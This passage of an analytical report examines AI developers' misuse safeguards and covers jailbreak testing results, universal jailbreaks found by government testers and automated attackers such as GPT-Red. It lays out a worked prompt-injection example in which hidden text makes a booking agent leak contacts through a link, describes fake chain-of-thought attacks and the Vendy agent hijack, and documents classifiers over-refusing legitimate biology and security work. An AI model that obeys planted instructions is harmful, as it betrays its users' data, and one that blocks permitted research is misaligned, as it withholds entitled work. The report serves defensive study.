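For Astra, OpenAI uses both activation classifiers and an updated version of the older topic classifier, and a flag from any of them sends the conversation to the reasoning monitor. This should raise recall but also cause more unnecessary checks. OpenAI also kept the model's safety training in biology separate from the training of the classifiers, so that the model and classifiers would be less likely to share blind spots.

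Astra itself refuses more reliably than Sol. In tests without the monitors, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biology prompts, compared with 94.3% for Sol, and to 97.0% of dual-use prompts, compared with 91.1%. It also wrongly refused 2.2% of benign biology prompts, twice Sol's 1.1%. That is a good trade-off if the tests resemble real use, though people who ask about biology all day will notice the extra refusals.

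A user can split a cyberattack into steps that each look acceptable and spread them over several sessions or accounts, so OpenAI assesses cyber risk over a whole operation. Its monitors restrict large-scale searches for security flaws and the chaining of exploits unless the user has special approval. When an account looks risky, the monitors read more context, and OpenAI switches Astra to a stricter setting in which it refuses most of the dual-use security work it would normally do.

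Short of banning a user, OpenAI can watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for special access, or withdraw only the advanced biology or cyber abilities. This is a sensible way to handle unreliable alarms, since a wrongly suspected user temporarily loses some functions rather than the whole account. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can also attach an identifier to each of their own users, so that one person's misuse doesn't have to shut down the service for everyone else.

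### Anthropic's fallback to a weaker model

According to Anthropic's system card (Anthropic, 2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model, with identical weights, sold under two names. Fable 5 is open to the public and has extra classifiers, while only vetted partners can use Mythos 5. The classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities or use it to build rival frontier models.

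In Anthropic's apps, a request that triggers a classifier goes to the latest Claude Opus model, which is less capable and has its own safeguards, and the app notifies the user. Developers who use Fable 5 through the API get a refusal with a reason unless they have set up a fallback. Without a fallback, an agent left running overnight could stop halfway through its task.

With a fallback, someone who asks an innocent question about blood tests still gets an answer after a false alarm, though perhaps a slightly worse one. Anthropic can therefore set its classifiers to trigger more easily than it could if every alarm ended in a refusal. It uses the term "safety margin" for the requests it blocks even though they are probably harmless. At launch, Anthropic expected the safeguards to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Even 1% would be far more sessions than people planning an attack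 are likely to account for, so most of the affected users must have meant no harm.

Anthropic at first blocked almost everything in biology because building a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company narrowed the block that August. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate permitted from restricted content, and described harmless uses in detail. After consulting experts, they produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

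Students, doctors and patients asking about symptoms gained most from the update. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology. The 85% figure measures only how often the classifier triggers. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught dangerous requests, but the announcement doesn't report recall before or after the change. A classifier can always reduce false alarms by flagging fewer requests, so without recall figures outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones more accurately.

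The cyber safeguards became stricter over the same summer. Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless coding. It also reports that less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could find the same flaws, so an attacker could get the blocked help elsewhere.

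Fable 5.1 triggered fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though Anthropic still expected it to trigger more often than Opus 5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the newest Fable and Mythos models still share one underlying model. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks where the safeguards sometimes intervene, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Although the average loss is small, the few researchers whose whole field is restricted may get no help at all.

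### Trusted access and the researchers outside it

Trusted access programmes give vetted users a version of a model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's main programme for security work is Daybreak Blue. OpenAI measured how many tasks its models completed with and without it, and the difference was very large.

| Task | Astra, normal access | Astra, Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol, normal access | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue |
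|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a proof-of-concept exploit | 2.4% | 92% | 5% | 90% |
| Cyber red teaming | 7.4% | 76.9% | 8% | 66% |

A proof-of-concept exploit shows that an attacker could use a flaw in practice. Defenders with hundreds of reported flaws need these exploits to decide which to fix first, and Astra normally produces almost none. Daybreak Blue access doesn't remove every limit. With it, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of arbitrary cyber requests in a separate test.

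The jump from 2.4% to 92% also shows that the safeguards leave the ability intact. Anyone who passes the vetting, or steals the account of someone who has, can use it, so the checks on users matter as much as the monitors. OpenAI requires individual users of Daybreak Blue to turn on stronger account security and continues to monitor them.

Anthropic has three levels of access for security work, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

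- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access adds exploit development and authorised break-ins. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users each, and they must show evidence such as professional accreditation. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
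- Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each organisation together with the US government and allows up to 25 users.

Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data remain forbidden at every level. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse, which may be hard for a security firm that has promised its clients confidentiality. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also lists reasons an organisation might not get access, including work mainly for military, intelligence or police customers, and a legal environment in which a government could force the organisation to hand over its access. A competent and honest security team could therefore be refused because of where it works.

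Biologists had to wait longer for access. In August 2026, Anthropic still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models while it built an access programme with the US government. By November, life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's biology programme gives approved organisations detailed answers to dual-use questions but still blocks weaponisation. It asks applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and to have a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. The scientist with the failed virus experiment might get a full answer through a university that has joined the programme, but not through a personal account.

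Some of the harm to legitimate users is well documented. In 2025, OpenAI's red teamers reported 25 cases in which ChatGPT agent seemed too cautious in safe conversations about biology. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges "high friction for some researchers" whose work is beneficial. When Fable 5 came out, pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* described a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions about biology, chemistry and security. SC Media reported that security specialists, including the head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force, had complained publicly that Fable 5 blocked harmless work. These reports don't measure how much useful research the safeguards prevented, because people who give up on a tool rarely report it.

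Vetting users may nevertheless be a better approach to biology than reading their messages. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that content filters work poorly in biology, because nobody can reliably predict what a new biological design will do and a novel threat may not match anything on a list. They propose that research institutions vouch for users, in a system modelled on banks' checks against money laundering. The argument is strongest for advanced design work, since a monitor can much more easily recognise a question about growing a known virus. An institution's approval also wouldn't stop an insider or someone using a stolen password. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore seem right to keep monitoring the people they have approved.

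Vetting and monitoring may still not stop the most capable attackers. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that Anthropic's protections were "speed bumps rather than barricades", which would slow people down but probably wouldn't stop those with time and money. OpenAI's threat model for High capability in biology also relies on slowing people down. Delay is a reasonable aim against a novice who needs months of help, but it is much less reassuring against a well-funded hacking group that needs only one working exploit.

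### Models that anyone can download

Developers run topic classifiers, reasoning monitors and fallbacks, and enforce bans, on their own servers. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without these safeguards. Only the safeguards built into the model remain, and users can retrain it to refuse less. The developer can't see or ban these users, and it can't withdraw downloaded copies if it later discovers a problem.

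Theft of a model's weights has the same effect. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights, could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers would not stop the thief, which is why both companies' frameworks include security as well as safeguards against misuse.

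A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can instead try to make the model less dangerous by leaving harmful material out of its training data. Unlike a monitor, this protection stays with every copy of the model, because the model never learned the material.

Removing every description of an attack from the training data might not stop a model from becoming a capable hacker, because much of hacking is ordinary programming, such as reading code, noticing mistakes and testing ideas. A developer can't remove those skills without making the model much less useful to its customers. Filtering might work better for biological weapons, which require more specialised knowledge that novices lack. But someone who obtained the filtered material could retrain the model on it or include it in a prompt.

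Open models also limit what safeguards on hosted models can achieve. If Fable 5 blocks an attacker, they can switch to the best model available for download, as the Amazon case illustrated with Kimi K2.7. Blocking requests on a hosted model therefore protects the public mainly against abilities that open models don't yet have.

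## Testing the misuse safeguards and judging whether they are enough

None of ChatGPT agent's safeguards was reliable on its own. The model gave some unsafe answers, and the monitors missed some dangerous content. Before launch, OpenAI had to decide whether refusals, monitors and bans together reduced the risk of a biological attack enough to satisfy its Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI expected an attacker to need weeks or months of help, so it worried most about universal jailbreaks, and it conceded that someone might discover one after launch. It accepted the remaining risk because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, because people seeking dangerous biological information might lose their accounts first, and because it expected to hear about public jailbreaks and fix them quickly.

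On this view, an attacker has to find a working jailbreak before OpenAI bans them, then finish the project with it before OpenAI notices the account or fixes the vulnerability.

Tests can check most of this, but the starting assumption of weeks or months is an untested estimate from OpenAI's work with biosecurity experts. It fits a novice better than a trained scientist who is stuck on a single step. For that scientist, a ban after the third useful answer may come too late.

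### Human attackers

OpenAI asked 16 people with PhDs relevant to biosafety to attack a pre-release version of the agent, which already had early versions of the monitors. All of them had tested OpenAI's biology safeguards before. Each chose a rubric, a scoring sheet for one of the routes to a weapon in OpenAI's threat model, and tried to get the highest score. They could combine several conversations in one submission, so the test also covered answers that look harmless individually.

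The testers made 179 submissions. They thought 110 were unsafe and flagged the other 69 as safe but worth a second look. In 16 cases, the score exceeded OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk. Before launch, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. It didn't publish how many of the 16 fell into each group, so readers can't tell how many were safeguard failures and how many were cases where the rubric was stricter than the policy. Testers submitted only the conversations they thought worth reporting, so 16 out of 179 (9%) isn't the safeguards' failure rate.

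FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the agent over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some but not all layers of defence. It concluded that the agent resisted biological jailbreaks better than other models it had tested in a comparable way. But it warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. This could undermine the race argument, because an attacker who fools the monitor may avoid both the block and the alarm that would lead to a ban.

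The UK's AI Security Institute found more serious problems. Over four rounds of testing, it identified seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched all seven, but when it published the system card, it had not yet given the institute the updated system for further testing.

The institute had advantages that a criminal wouldn't have. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists among them access to prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, the internal policy on biological misuse and the monitors' chains of thought. OpenAI also switched off account bans for the testers. By the time GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the institute had sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers, while others exposed mistakes in how it had configured the product or enforced its policies, which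 better model training wouldn't have fixed.

Towards the end of testing, according to OpenAI, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack on the full system and set off many alarms while developing one. The institute therefore expected ordinary monitoring to flag a real attacker and eventually lead to a ban. This is the most useful finding for OpenAI's argument because it is good evidence that finding a jailbreak had become risky as well as slow. The evidence is weaker for an attacker who spreads the search across many accounts, which OpenAI's threat model lists as a way around enforcement.

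OpenAI tested the bans separately. It sent two days of the red teamers' traffic through its enforcement system, which put every tester active on those days in the queue for high-risk review. Staff then reviewed and banned the accounts. A patient attacker who asked one careful question a day would be harder to notice than these testers, who were trying hard to get forbidden answers. OpenAI also didn't report how long the bans took or how many innocent users the same settings would have put in the queue.

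### The novice quiz

OpenAI also ran an experiment with people who resembled the novices described in its High threshold. After testing the method on its own red teamers, it had a vendor recruit contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology. They had at least a day to get used to the agent. Each took two 60-minute quizzes about producing a biological agent, one on abrin, a plant toxin, and one on anthrax. They could use search engines and other resources for both quizzes, but they had no language model for one and ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards on, for the other. Each quiz had 10 to 15 questions with long written answers, and graders gave partial credit for specificity and completeness.

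| Quiz | Average without the agent | Average with the agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 points |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 points |

The figures after the ± signs give 95% confidence intervals. OpenAI measured the agent's effect with Cohen's d, which compares the difference between two averages with the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary:

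d = (average with the agent − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

OpenAI decided in advance to look for a large effect, defined as d = 0.6. The published intervals imply a standard deviation of about 22 points on the abrin quiz, so an effect of that size would be a gain of about 13 points. The observed gain was 5.8 points, or a d of roughly 0.26. For anthrax, d is close to zero.

OpenAI then ran a one-sided test of whether the true effect was greater than 0.6. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as high as the observed one if the true effect were exactly 0.6. It was 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. A low p-value would have been evidence that the agent gave novices a large advantage, so OpenAI found no such evidence.

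That alone is not very reassuring, because a study with five participants would probably have found no such evidence either. But the agent, with its safeguards on, probably didn't have a large effect on these quizzes. If the true effect were 0.6, the probability of a result as low as the actual one would be about 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 for abrin and 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 for anthrax, so the evidence is borderline for abrin and quite strong for anthrax.

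The quiz results don't rule out a moderate effect. Combining the two abrin intervals, the true difference is plausibly between about −3 and +15 points. The agent might have made no difference, or it might have raised the average novice's score from 45% to almost 60%. With groups of this size, a standard test would detect a true effect size of 0.3 only a little more than a quarter of the time.

An average can also hide a large benefit to a few people, and a single capable novice could do great harm. The abrin scores varied about twice as much with the agent as without it, as would be expected if the agent helped a few people a lot. However, the anthrax scores varied about equally in the two groups, so the abrin pattern may be due to chance.

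It is also unclear why the scores stayed low. The safeguards may have blocked useful answers, or the agent may have had little to add to a search engine in an hour. A third group with a helpful-only version would have distinguished between these explanations. The difference matters because a jailbreak would remove the protection if it came from the safeguards.

OpenAI first described the quiz as an imperfect proxy that gave "some additional reassurance". Later in the same system card, it cited the quiz as its evidence that users couldn't collect dangerous information bit by bit over many sessions, writing that novices had been "unable to gain significant uplift". The quiz doesn't support that conclusion, because it lasted only an hour and OpenAI's own threat model concerns someone who keeps asking for weeks.

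### Automated attackers

By 2026, OpenAI had automated much of its search for jailbreaks. It used the equivalent of more than 700,000 Nvidia A100 GPU-hours to attack GPT-5.6 and its safeguards. That would take a single A100 about 80 years.

A jailbreak that gets past refusals is less useful to an attacker if it also makes the model worse at the task. OpenAI therefore tested its best universal jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI made further changes.

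This is a better test than counting refusals because it measures whether the attacker can complete the task over hundreds of steps. But the final 0% applies only to an attack OpenAI already knew about and had worked to stop.

OpenAI estimated that one measured part of its automated testing of GPT-6 Astra used 200,000 GPU-hours. That figure counts only the computing used by the model under attack, so it doesn't show that OpenAI tested Astra less than GPT-5.6. The automated attackers could see Astra's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies. Old jailbreaks and systematic variations on them no longer produced working exploits on ExploitBench, but the search for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development. OpenAI added protections against them and continued testing.

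OpenAI also measured how often the models resisted a fixed set of jailbreak prompts without monitors. Later in September, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

| Jailbreak prompts resisted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

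Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol partly because OpenAI's attacking models wrote the test prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra, which makes Astra's scores more credible. Astra also did better than its predecessors against attackers that could adapt over a long conversation.

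Attackers can choose whichever model is easiest to misuse, including the cheaper ones. OpenAI treats all three GPT-6 models as High in biology, yet Luna complied with about a quarter of the biology prompts. The monitors would stop some of those answers, but Luna depends on them much more than Astra does.

### Outside firms and SecureBio

Four private red-teaming organisations tested Astra's jailbreak defences. Unlike ordinary users, they received feedback on which layer had blocked each attempt. To count as a finding, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then checked how much of its ability the model kept. None of the four found a jailbreak that met the criteria, though they may have found weaker ones.

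SecureBio tested whether a version of Astra with safeguards refused the right biology requests. This version refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio counted evasive answers without real substance as refusals.

Astra therefore answered about one in six requests that SecureBio wanted it to refuse. This looks much worse than OpenAI's tests, in which Astra responded safely to almost all of the most severe biology prompts. The two organisations used different prompts and may have set different thresholds for what counts as unsafe. SecureBio also noted, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, that the answers it didn't refuse to give varied a lot in risk. Even so, someone who made a hundred such requests might get about 17 answers. OpenAI's argument then depends on the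 83 refused requests attracting enough attention to get the account restricted.

The share of benign requests that the model refused also rose, from 1% to 4.7%.

### Government testers in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic also gave US and UK government researchers access to Claude and its classifier system to look for jailbreaks, CyberScoop reported. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the researchers tested several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found universal jailbreaks, among other weaknesses. Anthropic changed the system's architecture and improved particular filters in response.

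By December 2025, the UK institute, usually known as AISI, had broken the safeguards of every system it had tested, although the level of protection varied between companies, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). Computer Weekly reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

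Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. Davies attributes the increase to engineering work on the safeguards rather than to smarter models. General capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), so a developer can't expect its next model to be harder to jailbreak just because it is more capable.

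Seven hours is a big improvement on ten minutes, but it is short compared with the weeks or months that OpenAI thinks a biological attacker needs. So the difficulty of finding a jailbreak adds little protection by itself. Most of the protection has to come from banning users while they search for jailbreaks and fixing the jailbreaks they find.

Skilled testers may also need less time as they automate their work. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automated methods usually make many attempts, which gives a developer more chances to notice the attack, but once someone has built the tool, an attacker needs less skill.

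AISI's results on GPT-5.6 are the strongest evidence against the claim that universal jailbreaks are hard to find. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before launch, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits, and they seemed to leave its hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

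AISI again had privileged access, including the exact wording of the policy, the monitor's reasoning and live feedback from the classifiers. An outsider would probably take longer. But four private firms had much of the same access for over a month, and OpenAI had fixed everything they reported before launch. OpenAI had also used its 700,000 GPU-hours. AISI still got past the safeguards, which suggests that many jailbreaks remained undiscovered.

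OpenAI reports no government test of Astra's jailbreak defences. AISI did examine Astra before release, but it studied whether a monitor could follow the model's reasoning. This gap is important because Astra is far more dangerous than GPT-5.6 in the domain where AISI's jailbreaks had kept succeeding. The clean result from four private firms is encouraging, but it would be much more convincing if AISI had also tried and failed to break the new safeguards.

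### Repairing jailbreaks after launch

OpenAI's process for fixing jailbreaks in ChatGPT agent starts with a report, which may come from social media, a bug bounty or OpenAI's own traffic monitoring. A dedicated team tries to reproduce the jailbreak, confirms that the safeguards missed it and patches the automated systems. The team also updates the policy and the safety tests if necessary, and may conclude that the model needs retraining.

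The bug bounty asks outside researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in biology. OpenAI selects participants by invitation and application. They must complete a "ladder" of several steps using a single strategy, so an isolated bad answer doesn't count.

With Astra, OpenAI runs a rapid-response programme around the clock. It is also working with other companies on a common system for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Shared ratings would help a repair team decide what to fix first and make it easier to compare one developer's claim of "no serious findings" with another's.

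Repair works best on jailbreaks that people make public. Someone planning an attack has good reason to keep a jailbreak secret, in which case OpenAI can learn of it only by detecting its use in traffic. The monitors may miss that traffic if the jailbreak works by evading them. Separate account reviews reduce this danger. So do the activation classifiers that OpenAI added in 2026, provided the jailbreak doesn't evade them too.

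In biology, fixing a jailbreak within several days could still interrupt an attacker who needs months. Cyberattacks leave much less time. In July, OpenAI argued that serious hacking help takes dozens to hundreds of turns, so the effort required would rise rapidly for an attacker who needed a fresh jailbreak for each turn. That is a good reason to worry less about jailbreaks that work only once. With a universal jailbreak, however, an agent can run through hundreds of turns unattended. Astra built its browser exploit in under two days. If OpenAI took that long to find and fix a jailbreak, an attacker might already have a working exploit and would keep it even after losing access to the model.

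Cyber safeguards have to stop an attack within hours, but OpenAI's monitoring system was weaker on cyber than on biology in the company's tests of GPT-5.6. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the system caught 80.6% of the dangerous cyber cases and 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases.

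## Defending agents against instructions hidden in web pages, emails and files

A prompt injection attacker only needs to write something that an agent will read, and the account running the agent belongs to the victim. Detecting and banning users with harmful intentions therefore doesn't help much. Anthropic notes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that a single planted web page can compromise any agent that processes it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a target.

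### How planted text becomes an action

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request, web pages and emails from strangers in the same context, and uses all of it to choose the next step. Developers label each part with a role, such as "user" or "tool result", and train the model to follow the more trusted role when instructions conflict. OpenAI calls this ranking the instruction hierarchy. The training does not guarantee that the model will follow the ranking.

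*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares hidden instructions with an older weakness in computers, which keep programs and data in the same memory. An attacker can disguise code as data and get the machine to run it. Modern systems can mark areas of memory as data that the processor must never run. Language models have no widely adopted equivalent, and one would be hard to build because an agent is supposed to act on what it reads. For example, if a venue's page tells visitors to use a separate form for groups over 100, a good agent booking for a group that size will use that form.

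In an invented version of the booking task, an attacker could exploit this as follows:

1. The attacker posts a fake venue listing. A line in white text on a white background tells booking assistants to submit the guest list through a link so that the venue can check its capacity.
2. The agent opens the listing in its text browser, which ignores colour. The line enters its context along with the price and the address.
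3. The agent takes the line for part of the booking procedure and gets the guests' names and email addresses from the user's contacts.
4. It opens the link with the list added to the end of the web address. The attacker's server records every address that anyone requests, so the list has leaked even if the page is blank.
5. The agent books a hall and reports that it has finished.

The user sees a successful booking and has no reason to look for a leak.

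Early injections could be as simple as a command to AI agents placed in a Wikipedia article. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes how attackers have since moved towards tricks that work on office staff. In one example from 2025, outside researchers wrote a polite email about a company restructuring. Among ordinary tasks, they included a request to find an employee's name and address in the inbox and submit them to a supposed compliance system, and they claimed that the assistant already had full authorisation. The attack worked in 50% of tests in which a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails for information about a new employee process.

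Attackers can also imitate the trusted parts of the model's context. *SecPO* (2026), a study of training against injection, assumes that an attacker can't insert a real role label but can write a convincing fake inside a page. In a "fake chain of thought" attack, the planted text imitates the model's private reasoning and cites an invented policy. The model may then continue as though it had already decided to obey.

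### Attacks on deployed agents

Researchers have hijacked several products that people were already using. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, describes EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak data without the user doing anything. When OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, experts confirmed almost immediately that it was vulnerable. Two days after the launch, the rival browser company Brave published findings that AI browsers in general were highly exposed, according to Tangermann in *OpenAI’s New AI Browser Is Already Falling Victim to Prompt Injection Attacks*.

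OpenAI also attacked a working agent in its own office. The agent, Vendy, was built by Andon Labs and runs a vending machine, talking to customers on Slack, setting prices and ordering stock. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that an automated attacker first practised on a simulation, then sent the real agent a message with made-up data identifying the sender as a trusted administrator. Vendy cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order.

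These cases show that attacks can work outside a benchmark, but not how often criminals succeed. OpenAI reports that the attacks it sees on ChatGPT usually try to get secret information out of a conversation, and that most of those it knows of fail because the model refuses. Its report wouldn't include attacks that succeeded without anyone noticing.

The largest public test suggests that no model was safe from hidden instructions in early 2026. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a competition in which attackers had to hijack an agent and hide this from the user. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and that every model failed at least once. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK and US government testing institutes helped write the paper on the competition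 (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

### Training against an automated attacker

Developers can train a model on examples of injections and reward it for ignoring them. Finding enough good examples is difficult. A model trained on a small, fixed collection may learn to recognise those injections but still follow new ones.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes training a second model to find attacks on the Atlas agent automatically, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding. The company then built another attack model, GPT-Red, on a much larger scale. It started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as the same stage of training took for one of its recent commercial models. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-Red.

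*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the training works. The system picks an ordinary task, such as searching the web or fixing code, and a place where an outsider could plausibly have written something. It gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the agent send a secret key to an outside server. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defending model, reads what the defender did and revises the text. Automatic checks then reject any final version that changes something a real attacker couldn't reach. The defender then continues its task with the attack in place.

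GPT-Red earns a reward if its attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes the user's task, so it can't do well by ignoring everything it reads. As the defender improves, GPT-Red has to find new methods. In early experiments with one defender, GPT-Red often settled on a narrow type of attack, so OpenAI trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses.

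GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios on a copy of Gray Swan's competition scenarios with GPT-5.1 as the target, compared with 13% for human attackers. Part of its success came from being able to test its drafts on the target many times. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that it misses.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The model resisted 95.9% of fake chain-of-thought attacks, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1, and every human-written attack in the competition set. OpenAI also ran harder tests, using some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks and whole categories of task that it had held back from training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks in these tests. That is a large improvement on earlier models, but the lower scores show that training on some attacks only partly protects against others.

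GPT-5.6 Sol improved little over GPT-5.5 on an outside benchmark. When Anthropic ran a newer set of Gray Swan attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Sol 20.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but Gray Swan and several partners built the benchmark, so the result deserves some weight. It suggests that much of the gain on OpenAI's own tests didn't carry over to attacks from other sources. Astra, which OpenAI trained with a further developed version of the same method, did much better than Sol on Gray Swan's attacks.

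GPT-Red has had less practice with images and with attacks that unfold over several turns. During training, it could alter only one tool result or a small group of files in each task. But an attacker who controls a web page and can also send email may be able to use each to make the other more believable. When people tested dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, the attacks that worked typically needed a lot of preparation, and either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques spread over several channels. OpenAI launched dots without fixing some of these known vulnerabilities, partly because the attacks were often hard to reproduce.

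### Filters on what the agent reads

A filter is a separate system that examines content before the agent acts on it. ChatGPT agent had several, which OpenAI could update quickly when it learned of a new attack. Anthropic's filters, which it calls probes, examine the results that tools return to the model.

Filters work best on text that looks like an attack. The restructuring email looked like office correspondence, and nothing in it was obviously malicious without the information that the compliance system was fake. OpenAI compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, and reports that filters usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind.

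A stricter filter would catch more attacks but also block more harmless content. For instance, an article about prompt injection may quote phrases found in real attacks. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes NotInject, a test set of harmless prompts that contain such trigger words. Developers can use it to measure false alarms.

In Anthropic's tests, probes reduced but did not eliminate successful attacks. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios against Opus 5 with extended reasoning switched on. Probes lowered the share of attempts that succeeded from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios with at least one successful attempt from 13 to 4.

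A different approach, called spotlighting, marks or transforms outside text to help the model recognise it as data. It is easy to add, but it still depends on the model not following instructions in that text.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

OpenAI also assumes that some attacks will get through. An attacker needs a source, meaning a way to influence the agent, and a sink, meaning an action that becomes dangerous when an attacker directs it. Almost any page on the open web can be a source, so controlling the sinks is often easier.

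In the venue case, the link was the sink, because opening a web address can send data contained in the address to whoever owns the server. OpenAI's Safe Url system checks whether an address would send a third party something that the assistant learned in the conversation. If so, the system either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. It would have a good chance of catching the guest list even if the agent had accepted everything on the page as true.

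ChatGPT agent's restrictions at launch also limited the damage a hijacked agent could do. Its terminal could fetch only a few kinds of material, which left fewer ways to send data out. Even a request for an image can carry stolen data, though, as the venue link did. Memory was off, so an attacker could steal what was in the current task but not what the user had told ChatGPT months before.

OpenAI went further in February 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people and organisations that attackers are especially likely to target. It restricts how ChatGPT can interact with outside systems. Browsing, for example, uses only stored copies of pages, so a hijacked model can't send a live request to an attacker's server. A stored page can still contain an injection that leads to a wrong answer, but attackers will find it much harder to get private data out.

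Restrictions like these are more reliable than training or filters because they don't depend on the model recognising an attack, but they also remove much of what makes an agent useful. An agent in Lockdown Mode couldn't book the venue, and dots have memory, live browsing and thousands of possible connections because customers want them. Developers of everyday products therefore combine narrower technical limits with rules about when the agent must ask the user before acting.

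### Separating commands from data

Since 2025, researchers have developed designs that try to make an agent's security independent of the model's judgement. Many build on the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In this pattern, one model has access to tools but never reads untrusted text, and a second model with no tools reads that text instead.

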